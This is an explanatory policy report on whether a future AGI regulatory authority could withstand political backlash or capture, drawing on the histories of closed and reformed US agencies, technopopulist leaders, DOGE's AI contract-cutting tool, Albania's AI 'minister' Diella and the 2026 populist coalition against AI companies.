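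The office had a governing board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats but was still accused of bias. Republicans had also promised to cut congressional staff. Ron Packard, the congressman in charge of the relevant budget, admitted that the office had "done a good job" but argued that other agencies could take over. The House voted to keep $15 million of the office's $22 million budget and move its work to the Congressional Research Service. An attempt to save the office in the Senate failed by 54 to 45, and negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close it altogether, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995).

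Congress never repealed the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 2019 the House voted to revive the office with $6 million, but the final budget left the money out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) took over some of the work but did much less of it, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The OTA had produced about 750 publications in a little over two decades, though many were background papers and memoranda.

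The Second Bank of the United States had far more public enemies. In his message opposing the renewal of its charter, Andrew Jackson objected that the bank had a near-monopoly and that renewal would give its stockholders a gift worth at least $7 million. But he did not rule out every kind of national bank, and wrote that one was "in many respects convenient for the Government and useful to the people".

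The bank's supporters made a compromise less likely. The introduction to Jackson's *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States* explains that the bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, and Senator Henry Clay sought a new charter four years before the old one expired, partly to challenge Jackson in the coming election. Congress passed a bill that changed the charter, but not enough to satisfy Jackson, and could not override his veto. The Supreme Court had upheld the bank's constitutionality in 1819, but that did not save it. Patient negotiation might not have worked, because Jackson was already hostile to the bank.

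### What did the reformed agencies have in common?

Four conditions may have helped turn public anger into reform: the critics needed the agency's work, the agency could meet their demands, it had support in both parties, and Congress could pass a reform.

| Agency | Critics needed its work | Could meet their demands | Support in both parties | Congress could pass a reform | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
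| FDA | Yes | Largely | Yes, for different reasons | Not needed | Reformed |
| Intelligence agencies | Most in Congress did | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Reformed |
| IRS | Congress did, many angry taxpayers did not | Yes, with less enforcement | Yes | Yes | Reformed |
| AEC | Yes | Not while it had both jobs | Yes | Yes | Split in two |
| OTA | Many thought others could do it | Only in part | Some | Yes, but closed it | Closed |
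| Second Bank | Jackson wanted a different bank | Perhaps | Enough to pass a bill | No, because of the veto | Closed |

The idea that agencies are reformed rather than destroyed when their critics need them fits the cases best, but it doesn't explain the IRS. A family that had lost its home to the tax collector had little reason to want taxes collected, but Congress did because the government needed the money. So whether the people able to close an agency need it seems to matter more than whether its critics do. Packard praised the OTA's work but still closed it, so those people must also think the agency is hard to replace.

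AIDS patients asked the FDA to move faster, which it could do while still doing its job. No single agency could have satisfied both the utilities and the safety campaigners in the 1970s, and the AEC was abolished, although its functions continued. The OTA could perhaps have worked faster, but it could have satisfied critics of its missile defence report only by changing the report's conclusions. A company that wanted an AGI authority to declare its model safe would be making the same kind of demand.

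Support in both parties did not save the Office of Technology Assessment. Republicans such as Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde wanted to preserve much of its work, but they lost. The Church Committee brought about lasting reforms even though the parties may have been divided over it. An agency probably gains little from a few supporters in the other party unless they can change the result of a vote.

The FDA did not need an effective legislature to reform, because it changed its own rules. An effective legislature did not help the OTA, because Congress could abolish the office as well as reform it. Majorities in both chambers could not save the Second Bank from a presidential veto. If reform requires a statute, an agency's defenders usually need the president's consent as well as support in Congress.

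These cases also give the backlash argument some support. Presidents could dismiss the heads of the FDA, the CIA and the IRS at will, and all three agencies survived. The AEC's commissioners had removal protection, private stockholders chose most of the Second Bank's directors, and neither institution survived. Political control may have helped the FDA, because elected officials had already asked it for a change the protesters wanted. An AGI authority that no politician could direct would need another way to learn of such demands and respond to them.

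But the pattern is weak. Congress closed the OTA even though it answered directly to Congress. The NRC went through two large reforms despite having the same kind of protection as the AEC. The AEC's conflicting duties also explain its end better than its commissioners' job security does, since both sides complained about those duties.

### Famous survivors and forgotten closures

A list of well-known cases probably makes reform look more common than it is, because agencies that survive are better remembered. The FDA still exists, so its historians can interview its staff, and veterans of ACT UP still argue in print about what their protest meant. The OTA is unusual among closed agencies because its former staff and admirers have preserved its reports and campaigned to bring it back. Many agencies closed since 1946 have no such following.

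Published histories probably overstate how often public anger reforms an agency, because historians write more about agencies that survive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 agencies faced serious public anger, and that 20 reformed and 80 closed. If historians wrote about half of the survivors but only one in 20 of the closed agencies, a reader would find ten reforms and four closures. Reform would seem to be the outcome in 71% of cases instead of 20%.

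The four conditions also come from the same six cases they are supposed to explain. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so with only six cases it is easy to find some combination that fits. Knowing the outcome makes it especially easy to judge whether an agency "could meet" its critics' demands. The OTA does not belong in a strict comparison, because few voters were angry with it.

A better test would begin with old newspapers or congressional hearings and list every agency that drew heavy public criticism in a given period, including those now forgotten. Researchers would then record whether each agency met the four conditions, using only documents written before the outcome. Until somebody does this, the conditions are only reasonable guesses about what helps an agency survive.

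### Do the closures of 2025 fit?

USAID fits this pattern fairly well. Most of the people who depended on it lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. The officials who dismantled it did not think they needed it, and they made no demand it could have met to stay open. The Education Department resembles the OTA because the administration thought other parts of government could do its work.

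The administration emptied these agencies without waiting for legislation, so their defenders in Congress had no bill to amend. If presidents can keep doing this, a Congress willing to pass reforms will protect an agency much less than it did in the 1970s.

The NRC's experience casts some doubt on the idea that an agency can save itself by meeting its critics' demands. In 2024 large majorities in both parties passed a law to make it license new reactors more efficiently. Longstreth and colleagues, whose organisation favours nuclear innovation, see signs that recent reforms are working. But the NRC was still carrying out that law in May 2025 when Trump accused it of "throttling nuclear power development" and ordered a wholesale revision of its rules.

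He did not try to close the NRC, perhaps because companies need its licences to run commercial reactors, but it still came under presidential control.

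## Why do some populist leaders adopt experts and AI tools?

Trump brought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under his control but kept it issuing licences, which suggests that he does not simply reject technocracy. Some populist leaders promise government by experts, and a few politicians have started to promise government by AI.

In *Technopopulism* (2021), the political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that populism and technocracy both oppose government by political parties. A party openly represents part of society, such as farmers or factory workers, and has to bargain with parties that represent other parts. It also has to claim that its programme is good for the whole country. In Democracy Paradox's *Chris Bickerton Defines Technopopulism* (2021), a podcast interview, Bickerton says this tension between the whole and the part is central to party democracy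 but "has simply gone" under technopopulism.

Populist leaders can adopt experts because populists and technocrats both see little need for bargaining between parties. Suppose a government must decide whether to halt an AI training run. Investors want the run to continue, workers who expect to lose their jobs want it stopped, and generals want the system for themselves. Parties would bargain over conditions or compensation. A populist would say that the people have already decided, and a technocrat would say that the question has a correct answer. A leader who combines these views, by promising what the people want and hiring experts to deliver it, has little use for a legislature.

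Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti therefore reject the hope that populism and technocracy, in the right proportions, will keep each other in check. They want more mediation between citizens and the state (Invernizzi Accetti and Gordon-Farleigh, 2023, *Interview with Carlo Invernizzi Accetti*). If they are right, a panel of experts would do little to restrain a leader who also wanted to bypass parliament.

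### Running the state like a firm

Buštíková and Guasti (2019), in *The State as a Firm*, describe a closely related style called technocratic populism. A technocratic populist uses the appeal of expertise to connect directly with ordinary people. He or she portrays opponents as corrupt or incompetent and encourages citizens to leave politics to the competent. Their main example is Andrej Babiš, a Czech billionaire who promised to run the state like a firm. In this analogy, citizens are shareholders, elections are their meetings, and the prime minister is the chief executive they appoint.

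Babiš talked constantly about numbers, from tax receipts to his own weight. He explained in one tweet how lowering the tax on draught beer would support pub owners, and said in another that he had thought of everyone who likes to go out for a beer. After his party, ANO, won the 2017 election with 30% of the vote, he first tried to govern with a cabinet of ANO ministers and non-party experts, but it lost a confidence vote and he had to form a coalition. He also proposed abolishing the Senate and shrinking the lower house, which he presented as efficiency measures. Buštíková and Guasti think these changes would have weakened the checks on him.

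They stress that technocratic populism is "not rule by efficient technocrats". The leader uses the experts' authority but need not follow their advice. Guasti also argues, in an article for the Illiberalism Studies Program, that populists and technocrats both see checks by other institutions as procedural constraints. An AGI authority that could refuse a prime minister would be one of those checks, even if it employed many scientists.

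A serious criticism of the concept is that it may describe how a newcomer campaigns rather than a lasting type of leader. *From Anti-Politician Technocratism to Anti-Immigrant Nativism?* analysed all the Facebook posts that Babiš and ANO published before elections between 2013 and 2023. The posts stayed fairly populist, but they gradually dropped the contrast between bad politicians and good managers. The political scientist Vlastimil Havlík partly disagrees. In ECPS's *Babiš’s Government Is Not Good News for the Quality of Czech Democracy*, he doubts that ANO is still the centrist party it was, but says that Babiš still presents himself as a skilful manager. Either way, a leader's respect for experts during a first campaign is weak evidence of how he would treat an AGI authority ten years later.

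### DOGE's contract list

DOGE, the White House unit that helped to close USAID, also used AI to decide what to cut. The best-documented case is from the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025, where Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, built an AI tool for DOGE. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the tool's code. The tool labelled contracts "munchable" if the department could supposedly do without them.

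Lavingia's program gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. His instructions told the model to spare core medical services and necessary consultants, but ProPublica found that they did not define either. The model also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. These mistakes are alarming, but they do not show how often the model was wrong across the whole list.

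The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the department cancelled about 600 without disclosing that AI had helped to choose them. ProPublica reported that Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancellations and found significant errors in the department's lists. Even if the tool had flagged all 655, officials would have kept about two-thirds of the contracts it flagged. Some cancellations may have been unrelated to the tool, because DOGE was already choosing contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived.

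Lavingia says that staff corrected the errors and that no contract ended "without human review". That review may have been a weak check. In Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, employees recall that in the earlier round they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited them to 255 characters. Nobody has shown that they had as little time with Lavingia's list. But an official who must justify keeping a contract by the end of the day, without knowing why a model flagged it, is hardly making an independent decision.

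Outside auditors have had trouble checking what DOGE did. Congress's auditor, the GAO, spent 18 months examining its data practices at six agencies, but could not establish how much access DOGE had to their systems or whether anyone had followed the security rules (DiMolfetta, *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, 2026). Two of the agencies disputed the GAO's right to investigate. Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit at all (FedScoop, *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, 2026). The GAO has had more success with an audit of cancelled computer contracts at the Department of Homeland Security, which found that the cancellations had not saved money (FedScoop, *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money*, 2026), though that audit was not about AI.

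Other parts of the government have adopted similar tools. The administration is using AI to help cut regulations, and Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that agencies will find the resulting decisions harder to explain and defend. In September 2026 the housing department announced a system to analyse every payment made by its grant recipients. Housing and technology experts worried that officials would use it politically and that small organisations would suffer most (FedScoop, *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, 2026). They were reacting to a plan, so their concerns are not evidence of what the system has since flagged.

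### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an avatar called Diella as the world's first AI minister. He promised it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Rama leads the Socialist Party and is not a standard example of a populist. But his offer was technopopulist in style, because he appealed to citizens' distrust of politicians and officials by offering software to replace them.

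Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. When it addressed parliament, opposition members banged on their tables until the speaker cut the session short after 25 minutes. The cabinet's programme still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber, according to Fortune (2025). Diella was hardly a minister in law, since a decree quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* gave Rama himself responsibility for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry". The law firm McCarthy Tétrault described a plan for Diella to help write tender requirements, set price limits and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing each recommendation.

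Diella's known work has been much more modest. Shehu reported in February 2026 that Diella was still a chatbot, and an IT expert told her there was no public evidence that it made decisions on its own (*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, 2026). New York Times reporter Lara Jakes had described it as the face of Rama's campaign against corruption, with speeches at international conferences (Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*). In August, IntelliNews still reported that Diella would "eventually" evaluate tenders (*Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*, 2026).

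On 17 November Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing. The headline of *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike* (2026), from the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, reports him as saying that everything passes through Diella. Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) uses the future tense, saying that AI will analyse risk. Less than a week earlier, Rama had said that the aim was a procurement process run entirely by AI (24 Orë's *Rama* (2026)). So 14 months after its appointment, Diella had given speeches and presentations, but there was little evidence that it had decided who won a contract.

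The agency that built Diella is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, IntelliNews reports. The contract to develop Diella was not among those tenders. Still, an AI system is only as independent as the people who can change its instructions. If Diella starts to judge bids, influence over public contracts could move from procurement officials in many ministries to the prime minister, who runs Diella.

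### Why keep an AGI authority?

A leader who wants to govern through AI would have good reasons to take over an AGI authority and keep it working. Its licences would give the leader power over developers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's terms and get protection from a court, but a company whose next model needed a licence from the president's appointees would risk much more by refusing.

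AI also reduces the number of people a leader has to persuade. A president who wants to cancel contracts, check how charities spend their grants or rewrite regulations normally depends on thousands of officials, any of whom may object, delay or talk to Congress. One engineer produced the list at Veterans Affairs. ProPublica noted that his models were already outdated, so his errors are a poor guide to what a government could do with late-2026 models. Better tools would make fewer embarrassing mistakes, so leaders would be more tempted to use them. A captured authority could clear such tools for government use and overrule evaluators who found them unsafe.

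A leader who wants the AI authority's powers can win an election on immigration or prices and then take the authority over without attacking it first. This is a problem for the backlash argument, in which discontent with the authority (step 3) gives politicians a reason to attack it (step 4) before they take it over (step 5). The authority might be popular at the time, and its popularity could even make it more useful to the leader, since a licence from a trusted body would reassure people about a company the leader favoured.

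A leader might not need the authority, however. Governments can buy AI directly from developers, and a president who was friendly with the biggest developers might prefer no regulator at all. Capturing the authority could also drive its skilled evaluators into industry, leaving the leader in control of a body that could refuse licences but could not tell which systems were dangerous.

### What did such leaders do with the expert bodies they had?

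Trump's record offers some support for the idea that a leader can capture an agency that has not lost its legitimacy. There is little sign that the public had turned against the Federal Trade Commission before he dismissed its Democratic members. The CDC fits the backlash argument better, because most Republicans had stopped thinking well of its work years before Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took charge of it.

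Babiš also found uses for the institutions he inherited. Buštíková and Guasti write that as finance minister he used his position to weaken his business rivals. Guasti (2020), in *Populism in power and democracy*, studied the Czech Republic from 2013 to 2020 and found that technocratic populists there tried to expand executive power. But Czech police and the EU's anti-fraud office still investigated Babiš over subsidies to his businesses, and he twice lost his parliamentary immunity. He called the investigations a witch-hunt. No Czech government could close the anti-fraud office or replace its staff, because it belongs to the EU.

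Rama's record is the clearest counterexample. Albania's specialised anti-corruption prosecutor's office, SPAK, began work while he was prime minister. In October 2025 it indicted his deputy, Belinda Balluku, over tenders for a €190 million road tunnel project, according to International IDEA's *Albania* (2025). SPAK is also investigating the agency behind Diella, so Rama does not seem to control it.

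Rama has an unusual reason to leave SPAK alone. He wants Albania to join the EU by 2030, and the country is under pressure to show that it is tackling corruption, so attacking SPAK could jeopardize the membership he has promised voters. An American president deciding what to do with an AGI authority would have no similar application to protect.

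## Would populist opponents of Big Tech defend a strong AI regulator?

Many populists campaigned for strict control of AI in 2026, and they might defend an AGI authority instead of attacking it, contrary to the backlash argument. An American president might therefore leave the authority alone for fear of losing votes, even without an EU application to protect, as Edi Rama has.

### A coalition against the AI companies

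*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". Conservative, progressive, religious and labour groups ratified it in New Orleans, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, announced it on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists early supporters as far apart as Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, and Ralph Nader, a consumer campaigner who has run for president from the left. By December, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration.

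In May more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter, organised by the conservative group Humans First, asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the signatories compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation, which the government already controls tightly. Many were pastors, as Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* points out. Their request went further than the administration would accept, since even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

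The signatories wrote that America had not become great by "allowing unelected elites to experiment on the public". Populists often talk this way about civil servants, but the signatories meant the heads of AI companies, and they wanted the government to restrain them. A regulator would then be on the people's side, but that might change, because an AGI authority would have to hire many of its evaluators from the AI industry, and critics could easily describe the regulators and the companies as one elite.

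Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders, probably the best-known populist on the American left, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI.

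It is hard to tell how far this unity extends beyond the leaders. The Future of Life Institute also organised the Assembly, one of its staff signed the Humans First letter, and it has run an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. In a poll published with the Declaration, 80% of 1,004 likely voters preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. Few people would oppose keeping humans in charge, so the wording probably inflated the result. But Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to Straight Arrow's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. Neither poll included a question on whether the president should be able to dismiss the regulators.

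### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters elsewhere approved five full bans and twelve partial ones. More than half of the measures were in Ohio, where an October poll found that 71% of residents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

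Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. A Gallup poll in March found that 63% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats would oppose an AI data centre in their area. But many of those who voted on the measures had concerns other than AGI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that these included electricity costs and local control. An AGI authority could do little about electricity bills. And people who have just made a local decision themselves may not want to give a bigger one to officials in Washington whom nobody can remove.

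A fight over state laws could turn this preference for local control into opposition to a federal regulator. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI framework that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the override. Companies may accept a federal licence only if it replaces state rules. An AGI authority created through such a bargain would start with some of the coalition against it, even if it never interfered with a town's right to refuse a data centre.

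### What did the industry's money buy?

The AI industry also spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. Its super PACs and the cryptocurrency industry's spent $250 million in total. By the morning after the election, the side they backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a known result. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that they had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side. The later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that they won all the races their candidates were certain to win.

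Much of the losing money probably came from cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI groups changed tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026, summarising Sledge's figures). Their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, still failed, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

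Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win Congress. But a party that gains seats across the country will beat many well-funded opponents for reasons unrelated to AI, so each defeat is not necessarily a vote for regulation.

The industry had done better in New York, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The two largest AI political networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against him, and some of it supported him because Public First favors regulation. Bores said the spending had drawn attention to AI, but other candidates may have drawn a different lesson. Greg Casar, the Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Politico that consultants were advising their clients to avoid the subject.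 A member of Congress considering whether to weaken an AGI authority would therefore face opposing pressure from voters and donors.

### What do the allies want built?

Sanders and Casar have the most detailed plan. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, which made Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which would cover much of what other people call AGI. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

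The bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, they would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

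This AGI authority would have very strong powers and almost no insulation. A cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure. A board of experts would provide "independent scientific and technical advice" but could not overrule the secretary. Sanders and Casar mention no fixed terms, removal protection or separate funding in their summary.

Only Congress could repeal a ban written into law, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular system is superintelligent. A president who wanted a favoured company to continue could appoint a secretary who always found that its systems fell just short of superintelligence. A president could also shorten the pause by quickly filling the department with people who would write loose rules, or prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

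Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump can veto the bill. He turned populist language against the people who want to regulate AI when he told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

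Bannon wants quicker action and would give the president more of the power. At the Assembly he said Congress would take too long to slow AI down, so "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan 2026, *Hit the brakes*). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the Humans First letter also asked Trump for an executive order. Trump could sign one in a day, but he or his successor could revoke it just as quickly.

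Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who proposed a 2023 AI framework with Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to asking for an independent regulator, though not one protected from the president.

| Proposal | Who would decide | Protection from the president |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | A cabinet secretary, within a ban set by Congress | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Humans First letter and Bannon | The president, or officials acting under an executive order | None that would outlast the order |
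| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | An "independent oversight body" | None specified |
| The Pro-Human AI Declaration | Independent overseers with power to prohibit systems | Not specified |

The Declaration uses "independent" mainly to mean independent of industry. It contrasts independent oversight with "industry self-regulation" and says AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules. It also says that decisions about AI's role in work and society need democratic support and should not come from a "unilateral corporate or government decree". An insulated authority that halted a project on its own judgement might appear to be issuing such a decree.

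Someone can therefore want very strict rules and still want the president to be able to fire the people who enforce them. J.D. Vance is an example. As a senator in 2024, he praised Lina Khan, the Democrat who led the Federal Trade Commission while it was suing large technology companies. A year later, he was vice-president in the administration that dismissed the commission's two Democratic members. He had admired Khan's actions against the companies, but his advice to Trump to fire mid-level bureaucrats suggests that he never cared much about officials' job protection.

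### China, pauses and ownership

*Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) describes the two allies' proposals as "far apart", and they disagree most sharply over China. Sanders wants a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, and compares it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union. Bannon wants to cut China off from American chips and technology entirely. If an AGI authority halted an American project while a Chinese company was close behind, Sanders could defend the halt as a step towards a treaty, but many of Bannon's followers would probably see it as a gift to the Chinese Communist Party.

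They also disagree about pauses. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the Humans First letter and wants Trump to reach an enforceable agreement with China. He praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their bill, saying "a more measured approach" was needed. So even some campaigners who want government approval of new models might object if the authority stopped all model development.

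Government ownership of AI companies is a less urgent issue but could matter more to a regulator in the long run. In June, Sanders proposed that the government take a 50% stake in the major AI companies through a public wealth fund. The president would nominate public representatives to the companies' boards, and the fund could pay dividends to citizens. Trump also showed interest in government stakes. Hawley objected that having "big government own Big Tech" would combine some of the worst people on earth, though he was open to taxing the companies to pay for a fund.

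A public stake would give the government a financial reason to let AI development continue. If the authority halted a leading company's work, the dividend might fall during an election campaign. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, but here millions of voters would also share the profits. Some of them might want the authority to be more lenient with companies they had previously distrusted.

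### The railway commission

Populists have helped to create a powerful regulator before. In the 1870s an American farmers' movement, the Grangers, pressed Midwestern states to limit railway charges. In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate charges for interstate journeys, and the following year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Merchants and some railway managers had also wanted federal regulation, so the farmers were only partly responsible. The commission's five members had six-year terms and legal protection against removal, and no more than three could belong to one party.

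In its early years, the Interstate Commerce Commission disappointed many of the people who had wanted it. In 1892 the new Populist Party demanded that the government own the railways. The same year a railway lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railway president not to seek the commission's abolition, because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates.

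But demand for control of the railways outlasted the commission's failures, and in 1906 Congress gave the commission power to set maximum rates instead of abolishing it. The Populists' 1892 platform also said that if the government took over the railways, government employees should come under civil-service rules "of the most rigid character", to stop the administration from using so many new jobs to increase its own power. Populists can evidently support insulating officials from politics when they fear the government as well as the companies.

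Popular support did not keep the Interstate Commerce Commission faithful to its original purpose. By the middle of the twentieth century, critics across the political spectrum accused it of protecting railways and trucking companies from competition. The farmers who had fought over freight rates were long gone, but the companies it regulated still followed its decisions closely. Few voters noticed when Congress closed the commission after 108 years.

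An AGI authority would have less time than the commission did. Farmers could see a freight charge on every bill, so they knew within a season whether the commission was helping them, and they could wait 19 years for it to get stronger powers. People who feared superintelligence might not be able to wait that long, and they would have no monthly bill by which to judge whether the authority was doing its job.

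### Two ways it could go

In the optimistic forecast, the coalition provides the organised support that a new agency usually lacks. Daniel Carpenter's history of American agencies suggests that a regulator is hardest to attack when groups with little else in common value its work. Unions, evangelical churches and consumer groups fit that description, and they have members in almost every congressional district. If a president dismissed the authority's head a week after she refused a licence to one of his largest donors, the coalition could easily explain to its members what had happened. Legislators who had just watched voters reject data centres would have reason to listen to them.

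In the pessimistic forecast, the coalition turns on the authority after a decision it dislikes. Suppose a new model passes every safety test, and its developer's customers plan to replace 50,000 office workers with it. If the law allows the authority to consider only catastrophic risks, it has to grant the licence. Sanders and Bannon both warn about job losses, and their supporters would learn that unelected experts had approved the system that replaced them. Restrictions could also cause anger. Casar has said he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and patients waiting for one would be angry if the authority blocked it.

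The pessimistic forecast seems more likely to hold for any single controversial decision, because most of the coalition's complaints concern things an AGI authority would not control. But the railway commission's history suggests that angry supporters may ask for a stronger regulator before they ask to get rid of it. They would probably resist industry attempts to abolish the authority or weaken its rules, even if they thought its officials had been too timid.

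Populist opponents of Big Tech would be much less reliable defenders against a president who wanted to take over the authority. Straight Arrow says Bannon aims to use presidential power directly against the technology industry. If a Republican president replaced the authority's experts with loyalists and promised to be tougher on Big Tech, Bannon's followers might well approve. Progressives would object, but some might accept the same from a Democrat, just as support for the Federal Reserve's independence shifted with the result of the 2024 election. The authority's strongest defenders would then usually be in opposition. They could make a takeover an issue at the next election, but stopping it in Congress would require votes from the president's party.

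## Can AI oversight be kept at a distance from politicians by other means?

A regulator whose own allies might welcome a president's takeover needs some other protection. One option is to move part of its work to private organisations, whose staff no president could dismiss. These organisations could test AI systems and perhaps write the rules for them. Several such plans appeared within weeks of the *Slaughter* ruling, just after politicians had exercised direct control over two AI companies.

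### The government's actions against Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February began when the company declined to give the military unrestricted use of its technology, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and announcing that no firm doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon understandably didn't want a supplier to decide which operations its product may support, but it could have bought from another company. Hegseth instead threatened Anthropic's sales to every private firm with a military contract, until a federal court blocked him.

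In April the Commerce Department dropped Burns, a researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, as its choice to run the federal AI testing centre. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, so the quarrel may not have been the reason.

The government had a better safety argument for the June order that led Anthropic to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos's hacking abilities had alarmed officials and business leaders. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the Commerce Department required export licences for both models after researchers found that users could get around their safeguards. The United States had never applied export controls directly to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Wilf-Townsend writes that Anthropic had spent the previous two months on a limited release and on briefing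 officials. Within days of the order, a large group of cybersecurity experts objected that it had harmed efforts to defend computer systems.

Wilf-Townsend suspects that the government singled Anthropic out, but OpenAI also came under pressure. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the demands excessive. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that informal negotiations later ended both restrictions. The evidence of favouritism is therefore mixed. It is clearer that neither company had a published standard to meet and that outsiders could not check whether the government was right.

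Trump had seemed to rule out such orders on 2 June, when he signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. That order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export controls turned these reviews into licensing that is voluntary in name only. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework for the reviews, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

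### Private testers and public decisions

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI systems. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, he argues that governing AI involves two jobs, measuring how dangerous a system is and deciding what to do about it. He would protect only the measuring from politics.

Under his plan, Congress or a government agency would set the limits on risk, and the federal testing centre would develop benchmarks and check that tests work. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would test AI systems and report to the centre. A verification organisation that lost its independence would lose its accreditation. Elected and accountable institutions would decide whether a developer should pay a fine or stop work.

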